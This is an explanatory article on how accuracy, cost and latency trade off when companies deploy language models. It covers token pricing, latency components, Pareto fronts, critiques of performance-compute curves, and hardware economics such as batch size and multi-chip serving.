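# Accuracy, cost and latency as joint objectives in deployed AI systems

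## What a deployed model's accuracy, cost and latency are

Accuracy, cost and latency measure how well an AI system serves its users. Accuracy is the share of tasks that the system answers correctly, or a stated quality score when answers are not simply right or wrong. Cost is what the deploying company spends on a request, in dollars. Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer. A company that deploys a model for customers or staff changes these measures whenever it picks a different model, lets the model reason for longer or pays for faster service.

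Much research on inference (running a finished model) considers only performance and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in arithmetic operations or, by proxy, in the units of text a model handles. Engineers who run services tend to consider accuracy, latency and cost, which *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) lists as requirements that AI systems must typically satisfy. Users spend both money and time waiting, and how these relate to compute depends on how a language model handles text.

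### Tokens and the bill

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a long research paper about 125,000.

The model handles a request in two phases, as described in a study of response times by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In the first phase, called prefill, the machine processes the prompt, and it can work on many tokens in parallel because they all exist already. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. Each token takes another run of the model, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 1,000 runs in sequence.

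Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the model of that name. The usual explanation is that a model can process thousands of prompt tokens in one run but needs a separate run for each output token, so an output token occupies the machine for longer. This explains why output tokens are priced higher, but it explains the size of the gap less well. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on both its small Claude Haiku 5.5 and its largest models, and the true ratio of costs is unlikely to be exactly five at every size.

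Reasoning tokens and cached tokens also affect the bill. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output even if the user never sees it. Providers also cache the processed form of a prompt's opening for a while so that later requests with the same opening can reuse it. Caching makes repeated input very cheap, at $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.20 for Claude Fable 5.2, but storing the text costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store it for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour, and estimates that the five-minute option pays for itself after one reuse. OpenAI says it calculates the total charge by multiplying each category's token count by its rate and adding the results.

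### The parts of latency

Time to first token is the wait before any text appears. Epoch AI started its clock just before sending a request and stopped it when the first text came back, so its figures take in the upload, the network, routing and queueing at the provider, the prefill and the writing of the first token. After that comes the time per later token, which is the reciprocal of the writing speed: a model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 0.02 seconds over each. If F is the time to first token, N the number of output tokens and t the time per later token, the latency T of the whole answer is

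T = F + (N − 1) × t

Longer prompts raise F by different amounts for different models. Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two OpenAI and two Anthropic models with reasoning switched off, repeated each length several times in shuffled order, and fitted curves to the results. For Claude Sonnet 5, every further 10,000 tokens added about 0.13 seconds, regardless of the prompt's length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they added 0.14 seconds at 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million. The timings for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy to determine the shape of its curve. Epoch AI attributes the difference to attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, but this is an inference from timings. If every token attends to all earlier ones, the amount of computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, and some designs avoid most of that growth.

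Time to first token can understate how long a user waits for a reasoning model's answer, because the first tokens may be reasoning that the user doesn't see. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, therefore reports time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning.

Published writing speeds need similar care. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* defines output speed as the tokens received per second after the first chunk of text arrives. Elsewhere, Artificial Analysis divides output tokens by the total request time, including the initial wait. A 400-token answer that starts after 3.6 seconds and then runs at 54 tokens per second has a speed of 54 by the first definition and about 36 by the second. The gap shrinks as answers get longer.

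When a model works as an agent, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, its latency also includes the time those tools take. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that Claude Fable 5 took about 28.5 minutes per task on a test of office work. Writing took most of that time, roughly 25 minutes for about 139,000 tokens at about 91 per second, and tools took about three minutes.

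### Throughput and the provider's costs

Latency is the delay one user experiences, while throughput is the number of tokens or requests a machine completes per second across all its users. One can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a machine generates 100 tokens per second when it serves one user, and 40 tokens per second for each user when it serves 50 together. Each of the 50 users waits two and a half times as long for the same answer, but the machine's throughput rises from 100 to 2,000 tokens per second.

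Throughput determines the cost per token. If this invented machine costs $36 an hour to run, the lone user's 360,000 tokens an hour cost $100 per million, while the 50 users' combined 7.2 million tokens an hour cost $5 per million. The hardware and model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the batch size, which is the number of sequences the machine processes together.

A company that runs its own machines pays this cost directly, while one that buys from OpenAI or Anthropic pays a price set by the provider. Epoch AI cautions that pricing does not necessarily reflect the cost of inference. For example, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for "Ultrafast" service on GPT-6.2 Astra until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March, though the computation for a request does not change on that date. From here on, "cost" means what the deployer pays.

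### Configurations

A configuration is a complete set of choices about how to answer requests, which together produce a given accuracy, cost and latency. Gravara and colleagues define a system configuration as a model for every role in the system and a value for every parameter, and they note that changing any one of these can affect accuracy, latency and cost. Here, the term also covers the hardware and the customer's tier of service.

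The most obvious setting is the choice of model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists models from GPT-6 Astra, for the hardest work, through Sol and Terra to Luna, for focused, high-volume tasks. The next setting is the reasoning budget, which providers often expose as an "effort" level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels for that model, from low to max. Effort changes how many tokens the model writes but not the price per token, and this can change the total cost considerably. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra costs $0.82 per task at low effort on its Intelligence Index, a mixed set of tests, and four times as much at its most expensive level. Effort also affects latency. Artificial Analysis gives 19.2 for the model at max effort and 9.4 one level down, apparently in minutes per task, for a difference of two points on the index.

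A deployer can also have the model answer the same question several times and choose among the answers using a method such as a majority vote or a separate scoring model. It can shorten prompts or arrange them so that more of the text comes from the cache. A deployer that runs the model itself chooses the hardware and batch size, while one that buys from a provider chooses a service tier. The table gives OpenAI's prices per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra.

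| Service tier | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast (through February 2027) | $24.00 | $120.00 |
| Fast | $16.00 | $80.00 |
| Standard | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Background, answer within 2 hours | $5.60 | $28.00 |
| Background, answer within 8 hours | $4.80 | $24.00 |
| Batch | $4.00 | $20.00 |

For the same model, prompt and number of output tokens, the price at the top of the table is six times the price at the bottom, and the customer pays the difference only for a faster response.

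Accuracy is harder to look up, because it depends on both the configuration and the tasks. Gravara and colleagues tested eight models on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Llama3.2-3B, a small model that ran on a single graphics card, solved 78% of them, and models that solved the rest cost up to a hundred times more per question. With only 100 problems, the margin of error on that 78% is about eight percentage points either way, so a gap of a few points between two configurations on such a test means little. Harder tasks could also change the ranking of the models.

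### One request, worked through

Suppose a company sends GPT-6 Astra a 100,000-token bundle of contracts and a question about them. At max effort, the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer. This example uses GPT-6 Astra, which is slightly older than GPT-6.2 Astra, because Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI have both timed it. It costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

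The input costs 100,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.00 and the output costs 5,400 × $50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.27, so the request costs $1.27.

Epoch AI's fitted curve for GPT-6 Astra gives a time to first token of about 3.6 seconds at this prompt length. Artificial Analysis measured an output speed of 54 tokens per second at max effort, so the remaining 5,399 tokens take about 100 seconds and the complete answer arrives after roughly 104 seconds. The user waits about 96 seconds before any of the answer appears. If the measured speed already includes the initial wait, the total is nearer 100 seconds.

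Input accounts for 79% of the bill but less than 4% of the wait. Output accounts for the other 21% of the bill and nearly all of the wait. A change that reduces the bill may therefore barely affect the wait, and vice versa. If 90,000 of the prompt's tokens were already cached, at $1 per million, the bill would drop to $0.46 but the user would save a few seconds at most. Halving the reasoning would cut the wait by about 46 seconds and the bill by only 12.5 cents, though it might also reduce accuracy.

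Paying for speed shortens the time a model spends writing its output. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times faster at double the price. A similar speed-up here would cut the 100 seconds of writing to 40, and doubling the rate would add $1.27, mostly for input tokens, which did not cause the delay.

### Dominance, objectives and limits

Comparing configurations on accuracy, cost and latency together requires a rule that does not depend on personal preference. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other available configuration dominates.

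| Configuration | Accuracy | Cost | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small model | 80% | $0.01 | 4 s |
| B: large model, little reasoning | 88% | $0.05 | 10 s |
| C: large model, much reasoning | 93% | $0.20 | 60 s |
| D: older large model | 86% | $0.06 | 15 s |

B dominates D because it is more accurate, cheaper and faster. Anyone who cares only about these measures has no reason to choose D, however much they value time or money. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because C is five points more accurate but costs 15 cents more and takes 50 seconds longer. A is the least accurate but also the cheapest and fastest, so nothing dominates it. The front therefore consists of A, B and C. If D answered in 6 seconds instead of 15, it would also be on the front, even though B is more accurate and cheaper.

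Fronts of this kind appear in product comparisons. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) plotted its index score against cost per task and found every effort level of GPT-6 Astra on the front. At max effort, the model tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points but cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63. An equal score at a lower cost is enough for it to dominate Claude Fable 5.1 on those two measures. The chart did not include latency, so it doesn't show which model is better for users who need fast responses.

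Dominance treats each measure as an objective, so higher accuracy and lower cost and latency are always better. People often want a limit instead, which a configuration either meets or fails, with no credit for doing better than the limit. For example, a phone assistant might need to reply within two seconds to keep a conversation going, and replying in one second may add no value. The industry calls a promise about service quality, such as answering 99% of requests within two seconds, a "service-level objective", although in optimisation terms it is a limit.

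A limit is binding if it rules out the configuration that a company would otherwise choose. Suppose a company wants the highest accuracy available for at most $0.10 a request and within 15 seconds. It chooses B. It would choose B even without the time limit, because C is too expensive, so the time limit is not binding. If the budget rises to $0.25, the company can afford C, but C takes longer than 15 seconds, so the time limit becomes binding.

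## Performance-compute curves and the argument that they are incomplete

Compute is the usual candidate for a single number to represent both cost and latency, which would make configurations easier for a company to compare. Researchers who study inference scaling, or using more compute per answer to improve accuracy, plot accuracy against compute for each method and compare the curves. Since 2025, several papers have argued that these curves leave out too much to guide a deployment.

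### Spending a fixed budget

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how a model should spend a fixed amount of compute on a given prompt. They call the best way of doing so the compute-optimal strategy. For a prompt q and a compute budget N, it is

θ*(q, N) = the θ that maximises P(y = y*), where y is drawn from Target(θ, N, q)

Here θ is the method's settings, such as how many attempts to make and how often to revise each one. Target(θ, N, q) is the distribution of answers the model produces with those settings and that budget, and y* is the correct answer. The strategy picks the settings most likely to give a correct answer within the budget. The budget is the only limit, and neither price nor time appears in the formula.

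Snell and colleagues tested the idea on 500 competition math problems from the MATH benchmark, using versions of Google's PaLM 2 model that they trained for the purpose. Their baseline was best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers independently and a second model, the verifier, picks the one it scores highest. They compared this with beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions at each step, and with having the model revise its own answers in sequence.

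The best method depended on how hard the question was. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, and a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Beam search beat best-of-N on fairly hard questions, but on easy ones it got worse as the compute budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the verifier. No method helped much on the hardest fifth of questions.

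Matching the method to the difficulty saved up to three-quarters of the compute. With matching, 16 generated answers did nearly as well as 64 under best-of-N in the search experiments, and 64 did better than 256 in the revision experiments. Snell and colleagues judged each question's difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers, eight times the largest budget in their search experiments, and did not count that compute. The reported saving therefore assumes that judging difficulty takes no compute, though they note that a deployed system could reuse some of this work when it searches for an answer.

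Snell and colleagues also compared extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger. The larger model needs about 14 times the compute for both training and inference. With the same total compute, a smaller model can use the difference for inference. The amount available depends on R, the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it was trained on. Under their formula, the smaller model gets about 258 times its normal inference compute when R is 0.16, but only about 16 times when R is 22. Extra inference compute generally performed better on easier questions and at low R, and the larger model performed better on hard questions or at high R. They expect many large commercial services to have a high R, so their result favours the larger model in many cases that matter to deployers.

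### Samples, tokens and operations

The budget N can be measured in several ways. Snell and colleagues mostly count sampled answers. By that count, 16 simultaneous attempts and 16 successive revisions use the same budget, although the model must finish each revision before starting the next and process up to four earlier answers again each time.

Other researchers count tokens or arithmetic operations. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) looks for the model size and number of generated tokens that minimise the error rate for a fixed number of operations. It calculates the operations from the model's size, the tokens and the method, with no term for hardware or price. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) links the three ways of counting with a formula adapted from earlier work:

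C = F × (P + D × k)

C is the total number of operations, F the operations per token, P the prompt's length, D the length of each answer and k the number of attempts. The prompt counts only once because all attempts share it.

Which of two models uses more compute can depend on whether compute is measured in tokens or operations. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters makes ten attempts of 2,000 tokens each at a question with a 1,000-token prompt, for a total of 21,000 tokens if the prompt is processed once. A model with 300 billion parameters that makes one attempt of the same length processes 3,000. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, an approximation Snell and colleagues also use, the small model performs about 1.3 quadrillion operations and the large one 1.8 quadrillion. The small model therefore uses seven times as many tokens but 30% fewer operations.

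Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define the curve generally as G(B), the expected score of the answer a system returns with budget B, averaged over the tasks and the system's own randomness. They ask researchers to state the unit of B and to include the resources used to choose among answers, which can be large. Comparing every pair of N answers, for example, takes on the order of N² comparisons. They also hold that latency, throughput and memory do not fit into a single budget and that researchers should report them separately.

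### Recent curves

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have produced some of the widest-ranging curves. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with token budgets far larger than evaluators normally allow. The budgets count all input, output and reasoning tokens. The table shows the average gain from extending the usual budget.

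| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

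More compute helps on some tasks, but on HealthBench, using 625 times the usual compute budget produced almost no improvement. The gains on the first two benchmarks also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

The TerminalBench budget was originally a limit of 3.3 hours, and the SWE-Bench Pro budget was a limit of 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues converted both to tokens by measuring how many tokens their own runs had used by the time each limit would have applied. This puts every benchmark on one scale, but it turns TerminalBench's time limit into a compute limit.

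Their scores also overstate the success a user would see, because a model could submit many answers and a task counted as solved if any of them was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, the solve rate fell on most benchmarks.

Hariri and colleagues measured the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it. They collected 80 answers per question from each of 20 model configurations on 120 competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the highest single-attempt accuracy, at 75.6%. At least one of its 80 answers was correct for 91.7% of the questions, but choosing the most common answer raised its accuracy to only 78.3%, and choosing the answer with the highest average token log probability lowered it to 65.8%. A curve that counts a question as solved whenever any attempt succeeds can therefore rise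 steeply while the accuracy that users see barely improves or even falls.

Many of these curves have a similar shape. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy from repeated attempts often rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. If going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens adds three points, the next three points take another 20,000 tokens.

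Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, found the same pattern while training a ByteDance model for competitive programming. As training went on, the model used more reasoning tokens, and its accuracy rose with the logarithm of their number. They used this relationship to compare training recipes. Training the model to check solutions beforehand raised its accuracy from about 33% to about 38% at a similar average length of around 70,000 tokens. Their full system runs up to 16 parallel threads, each with up to 16 rounds of writing and checking, and uses 7.6 million tokens per problem on average.

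Extra compute can also fail to help. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a November test of how well agents organise scattered information, compared GPT-5.6 Terra at two reasoning efforts. The higher effort used 12% more tokens and lowered the average score by 1.0 point, though the confidence interval for the change includes zero. A majority vote over three runs added half a point but used three times the tokens.

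### What the curves are good for

The main advantage of measuring compute is that it stays the same when prices and machines change. When OpenAI raises its Ultrafast price in March 2027, a chart of the service's accuracy against dollars will go out of date, but a chart of its accuracy against tokens will still be correct. Someone repeating the experiment on different hardware can also expect similar token counts, but not similar running times.

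Published latency figures are particularly hard to compare. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) warns that two papers may both report "inference latency" and mean different quantities, or may both claim record throughput on workloads that share only a model family. Token counts are closer to a common unit than seconds measured on different machines under different loads. However, *InfoOrgBench* takes its counts from the software that runs each agent and cautions that they are not fully comparable between programs.

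The curves also separate kinds of improvement that a single score combines. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and only sometimes by using fewer tokens. A test with one small budget would miss much of that progress, so they recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of budgets, especially where the results are relevant to safety.

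### The argument against relying on them

Three papers object to using compute alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, call token budgets an incomplete measure for real deployments. They keep Snell and colleagues' formula but replace the compute budget N with a time limit T. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025), the choice of method for each query takes both token cost and latency into account. Jung, Ricky and Chatni (2025), in *3D Optimization for AI Inference Scaling*, argue more generally that analyses of the trade-off between accuracy and compute leave out limits on cost and latency.

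Even some work on deployment settings still takes the older approach. *InferOpt* (2026) searches for configurations that lose little quality and use few resources. It calculates resource use from the model's design, such as the average number of specialised sub-networks the model activates, and does not measure latency, memory or energy.

Spelled out, the argument against relying on the curves has four premises:

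1. Money and waiting time limit what a company can deploy.
2. The amount of compute that a configuration uses determines neither its cost nor its latency.
3. So a configuration's place on a performance-compute curve does not show whether it is affordable or fast enough.
4. Leaving out an objective can discard the best configuration for some user and keep configurations that nobody can deploy.

The conclusion is that a performance-compute curve is not enough for choosing what to deploy.

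The best evidence against the first premise comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025). It found that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and its interviewees considered running costs negligible compared with the cost of expert labour. Such companies may face no binding limit on cost or latency, in which case the most accurate configuration is the best one. But the premise requires only that some companies face a binding limit. Five of the 20 teams studied in depth needed responses in real time, and some teams with heavy workloads had chosen open models because proprietary ones were prohibitively expensive.

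The second premise is weakest when a company changes only how long the model reasons. With the same model, provider and service tier, every extra reasoning token adds the same amount to the bill and about the same amount to the wait, so compute predicts both quite well. It stops doing so when other settings change, such as the service tier. Wang and colleagues found that the method using the least compute is not always the fastest. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) cut the time to generate an answer by up to 24.1% by using extra compute to have the model draft its answer while it was still reasoning.

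A defender of the curves can answer the third premise by arguing that a deployer can convert compute into money and time. *MO-CAPO* (2026), a method for improving prompts, does something close to this. It weights input and output tokens by current prices or, for a company that runs its own machines, by measured speed and the cost of the hardware. The conversion works if a paper reports input and output tokens separately and states which steps ran at the same time. A single total is much less useful. Ten million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra cost $400 if they are all output, $80 if they are all new input and $4 if they are all cached input. McFadyen and colleagues give their budgets as single totals, so a deployer would need the breakdown to work out a price.

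Gravara and colleagues found that accuracy, cost and latency rose together when they compared individual models. If that were always so, a configuration that looked good on two measures would usually look good on all three, and the fourth premise would matter little. But each of those models answers in one fixed way, and the pattern need not hold when a company can also pay for faster service or run several attempts at once. In the earlier table of four configurations, a version of D that answered in 6 seconds would be the most accurate choice for a user who could wait no more than 8 seconds, but someone choosing from a chart of accuracy against cost would discard it in favour of B.

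The opposite mistake is to keep a configuration that is too slow or expensive to use. The ByteDance system's 7.6 million tokens per problem would cost about $300 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard output price, and the rounds within each line of work must run one after another. That may be acceptable for a rare and valuable problem, but few companies could offer it as an ordinary coding assistant. *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (2026) tries to avoid both mistakes by finding the Pareto front across quality, latency and cost, then labelling the best configuration when latency, throughput or cost matters most.

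The argument applies to deployment decisions. ByteDance's researchers were comparing ways to train a model, and the UK institute wanted to know what models can do when evaluators give them a large budget. Neither was choosing a service whose answers users would pay and wait for, so the four premises give them no reason to stop plotting accuracy against compute.

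## Why compute fixes neither cost nor latency

The argument against performance-compute curves depends heavily on its second premise, that the compute a configuration uses determines neither its cost nor its latency. Engineers had evidence for this before reasoning models existed. Later work traced the cause to the hardware, where a chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory or waiting for other chips. A count of arithmetic operations does not include that time.

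### Operation counts and measured speed

Researchers usually judge a model's efficiency by its number of parameters (the values it learns in training), the number of operations it performs per input or its measured speed. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that these measures can rank the same models differently, although researchers often assume that they agree. In its plots of accuracy against operations or parameters, EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers designed to use few operations, were on the Pareto front. In its plot of accuracy against throughput on a graphics chip, another family, the Swin Transformers, replaced them there.

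A model's shape can also affect its speed, even when the number of operations is similar. Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small image model either by adding layers or by widening each layer. A 48-layer version and a wider version needed similar numbers of operations, and the deeper one looked clearly better on a chart of accuracy against operations. On a chart of accuracy against time per image, the wider one was not necessarily worse. A chip can do the arithmetic within a layer in parallel, but it has to finish one layer before it starts the next.

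Among variants of a single model family, most of the measures rose and fell together, so an operation count is a safer guide for choosing between sizes of one model than for comparing unrelated designs. The team recommended reporting every available measure.

Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) found in *The Framework Tax* that software is one reason compute doesn't determine latency in language models. They timed BERT, a 2018 model for tasks such as classifying text, and several successors designed to be more efficient. One of these, the Funnel Transformer, shortens its internal representation of the text as it goes, so it needs 42% fewer operations than BERT. It trains 33% faster than BERT but takes longer to process a text once trained.

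The delay arises because the main processor sends the graphics chip a separate instruction for each step of the model, and each instruction takes a roughly fixed time to send. If the steps are small, the chip finishes each one early and waits for the next. The Funnel Transformer does less arithmetic but has more steps. In the same tests, BERT took 13.6 milliseconds to process one short text. A version with layers twice as wide took 13.4 milliseconds, as did the original model with four texts at once. On single texts, BERT ran more slowly on Nvidia's A100 chip than on the older V100, although the A100 can do 2.75 times as many operations per second.

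This overhead matters most for small models handling few requests. Fernandez and colleagues found that at a batch size of one, a package that compiles the model in advance was about 71% faster than the usual research software, but above a batch size of about 16 there was little difference between packages. The models that companies now deploy are far larger than BERT, and their main delays have other causes.

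### One chip and the critical batch size

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, uses a chip's specifications to calculate how fast and cheaply it can serve a given model. The simplest case has one chip, short texts and a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

To write the next token for every sequence in a batch, the chip has two jobs. It reads the model's parameters from memory, and it performs about two operations per parameter for each sequence. One reading serves the whole batch, whereas the arithmetic grows with the number of sequences. The chip can do both jobs at once, so the slower one sets the pace:

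token latency = the larger of (p × w ÷ m) and (2 × w × b ÷ c)

chip time per token = token latency ÷ b

Here w is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, m the bytes the chip can read from memory per second, c the operations it can perform per second and b the batch size. The cost per token is the chip time per token multiplied by the chip's rental price.

The critical batch size, b*, is the one at which the two jobs take equally long. Setting them equal and solving for b gives

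b* = p × c ÷ (2 × m)

The number of parameters cancels out, so the critical batch size depends on the chip and the number format but not on the model. Erdil's figures for Nvidia's H100 are a memory speed of 3.3 trillion bytes per second, 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a rent of $2 an hour. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so b* is 2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 3.3 × 10¹²), or about 303 sequences.

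A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 billion bytes, which the H100 reads in 4.85 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one sequence takes only 0.016 milliseconds. The table applies the formulas at four batch sizes.

| Batch size | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 ms | 206 | $2.69 |
| 30 | 4.85 ms | 206 | $0.09 |
| 303 | 4.85 ms | 206 | $0.009 |
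| 606 | 9.70 ms | 103 | $0.009 |

Every token in the table takes the same 16 billion operations, so compute per token does not explain why a token costs 300 times as much at a batch size of 1 as at 303, or why it takes twice as long at 606 as at 303.

The table also shows no trade-off between cost and speed. Adding a sequence makes every token cheaper without slowing anyone down until the batch reaches the critical size, after which it slows everyone down and saves nothing. No other batch size is therefore cheaper or faster than 303, and a company with more requests than that should start a second machine. If real services worked like this, no provider would have a reason to sell faster service at a higher price, and a user would wait no longer in a batch of 50 than alone.

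These figures also assume that the hardware reaches its stated speeds. Erdil assumes elsewhere that an H100 sustains about 70% of its stated arithmetic speed and 75% of its stated memory speed. At those rates, the critical batch size falls to about 283 and the top speed for this model to about 155 tokens per second.

### More chips, more speed, more cost

A provider that wants to go faster than one chip allows can split the model across several. Each chip then reads only its share of the parameters. After each major step of the calculation, however, the chips have to combine their partial results over a network, and each exchange takes time. At the critical batch size, Erdil's formula becomes

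token latency = 2 × l × r × h × (√n − 1) + p × w ÷ (n × m)

where n is the number of chips, l the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer (normally four) and h the delay for one hop between neighbouring chips, about a millionth of a second. The square root appears because chips can divide a large matrix by both rows and columns, so that each exchange involves only about √n of them. The data then go round that group twice, once to add up the partial results and once to hand out the total.

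Adding chips shrinks the reading time and lengthens the network delay. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, shows how the two balance. One chip would need 42.4 milliseconds to read the parameters, if they fitted in its memory, and l × r × h is 0.32 milliseconds. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the fastest group size:

n* = (42.4 ÷ 0.32)^(2/3) ≈ 26

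Erdil reports a maximum of 234 tokens per second for this model, on 26 chips. The same formula gives the following speeds and costs for other group sizes, assuming a batch of 303 and chips at $2 an hour.

| Chips | Tokens per second for each user (to the nearest 5) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | $0.08 |
| 8 | 155 | $0.09 |
| 16 | 220 | $0.13 |
| 26 | 235 | $0.20 |
| 64 | 195 | $0.60 |

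Going from 8 chips to 16 makes the answer about 40% faster and about 40% more expensive. Going from 16 to 26 makes it only about 7% faster but about 50% more expensive. The 64-chip group is both slower and more expensive than the 26-chip group, so even a customer with unlimited money should stop at 26. Every row uses the same 140 billion operations per token.

Erdil shows that for large models the fastest setting costs about three times the minimum. At the fastest group size, the chips spend about twice as long on network communication as on reading memory, so each token occupies them for about three times as long as the memory reads alone would take. The ratio in the table is about 2.6 because the factor of three is an approximation that holds only for large groups.

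In practice the range of costs is much wider, and Erdil calls the factor of three unrealistic. The formula includes network delay but ignores the limited bandwidth of real links, and the chips exchange more data as the batch grows. To answer quickly, a provider has to shrink the batch below the critical size. Fewer sequences then share each read of the parameters, so the cost per token rises, as in the upper rows of the one-chip table.

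Erdil's fuller model adds this limit, more exact network delays and the memory that attention needs, and it predicts lower speeds. Even with parameters stored in 8 bits instead of 16, Llama 3 70B reaches at most 152 tokens per second on H100s. A commercially sensible setup for the 16-bit version, with a batch of 127 on eight chips, runs at 69 tokens per second and costs $0.52 per million tokens, compared with about $0.11 for the arithmetic alone.

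To decide which setup is sensible, Erdil assumes that a token's value to buyers is proportional to some power of the speed at which it arrives. A power of about three made the predictions fit the prices and speeds that providers offered in 2024. A token that arrives twice as fast would then be worth eight times as much. That is a large premium to infer from a few price points, and it holds only if the rest of the model is right.

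The model has some independent support. Its simple version predicts that time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Google engineers had reported best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest does about 67 times as much arithmetic per token as the smallest and takes eight times as long.

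On its own, Erdil's fuller model could not explain the speed of the fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B, even with 8-bit parameters. Erdil had to assume that the provider used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single run. This takes extra arithmetic, since both models process every token and the large one rejects some of the drafts, so the method would look worse on a chart of accuracy against compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, however, Erdil's model predicts that it raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises from $6.54 to $7.33.

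### The memory traffic of long answers

Both of Erdil's worked cases assume short texts. With long texts, the model also has to fetch its key-value cache from memory. This cache is a record of every token the model has processed, and the model reads it each time it writes a new token. Each sequence has its own cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount of cache data read per token.

Erdil works this out for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they write. At $2 an hour for an H100, that reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so cache traffic exceeds parameter traffic once more than seven sequences share the machine. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about 60 kilobytes per token, and Erdil expects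 the model to be about six times cheaper at this context length when the service is slow.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, applied the same point to inference scaling. They argue that earlier scaling studies, including the one by Snell and colleagues, counted operations and overlooked memory traffic, which often decides how long a long answer takes. Their measure adds the two together, converting memory traffic into operations at the rate of the chip. For one attempt at a question with a short prompt, it comes to roughly

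cost = 2 × w × L + (r + I) × D × L²

Here L is the number of tokens written, D is the size of the cache per token, and r is a constant that depends on the model's attention design. I is the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to move one unit of data.

The first term is the usual operation count, which doubles when the answer doubles in length. The second term quadruples, because each new token attends to all the tokens before it. By their estimate, attention costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as the arithmetic on the parameters once an answer passes about 4,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model.

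The problem is worst for small models, because their caches are large relative to their size. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has over fifty times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes of cache for the same number of tokens. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times larger.

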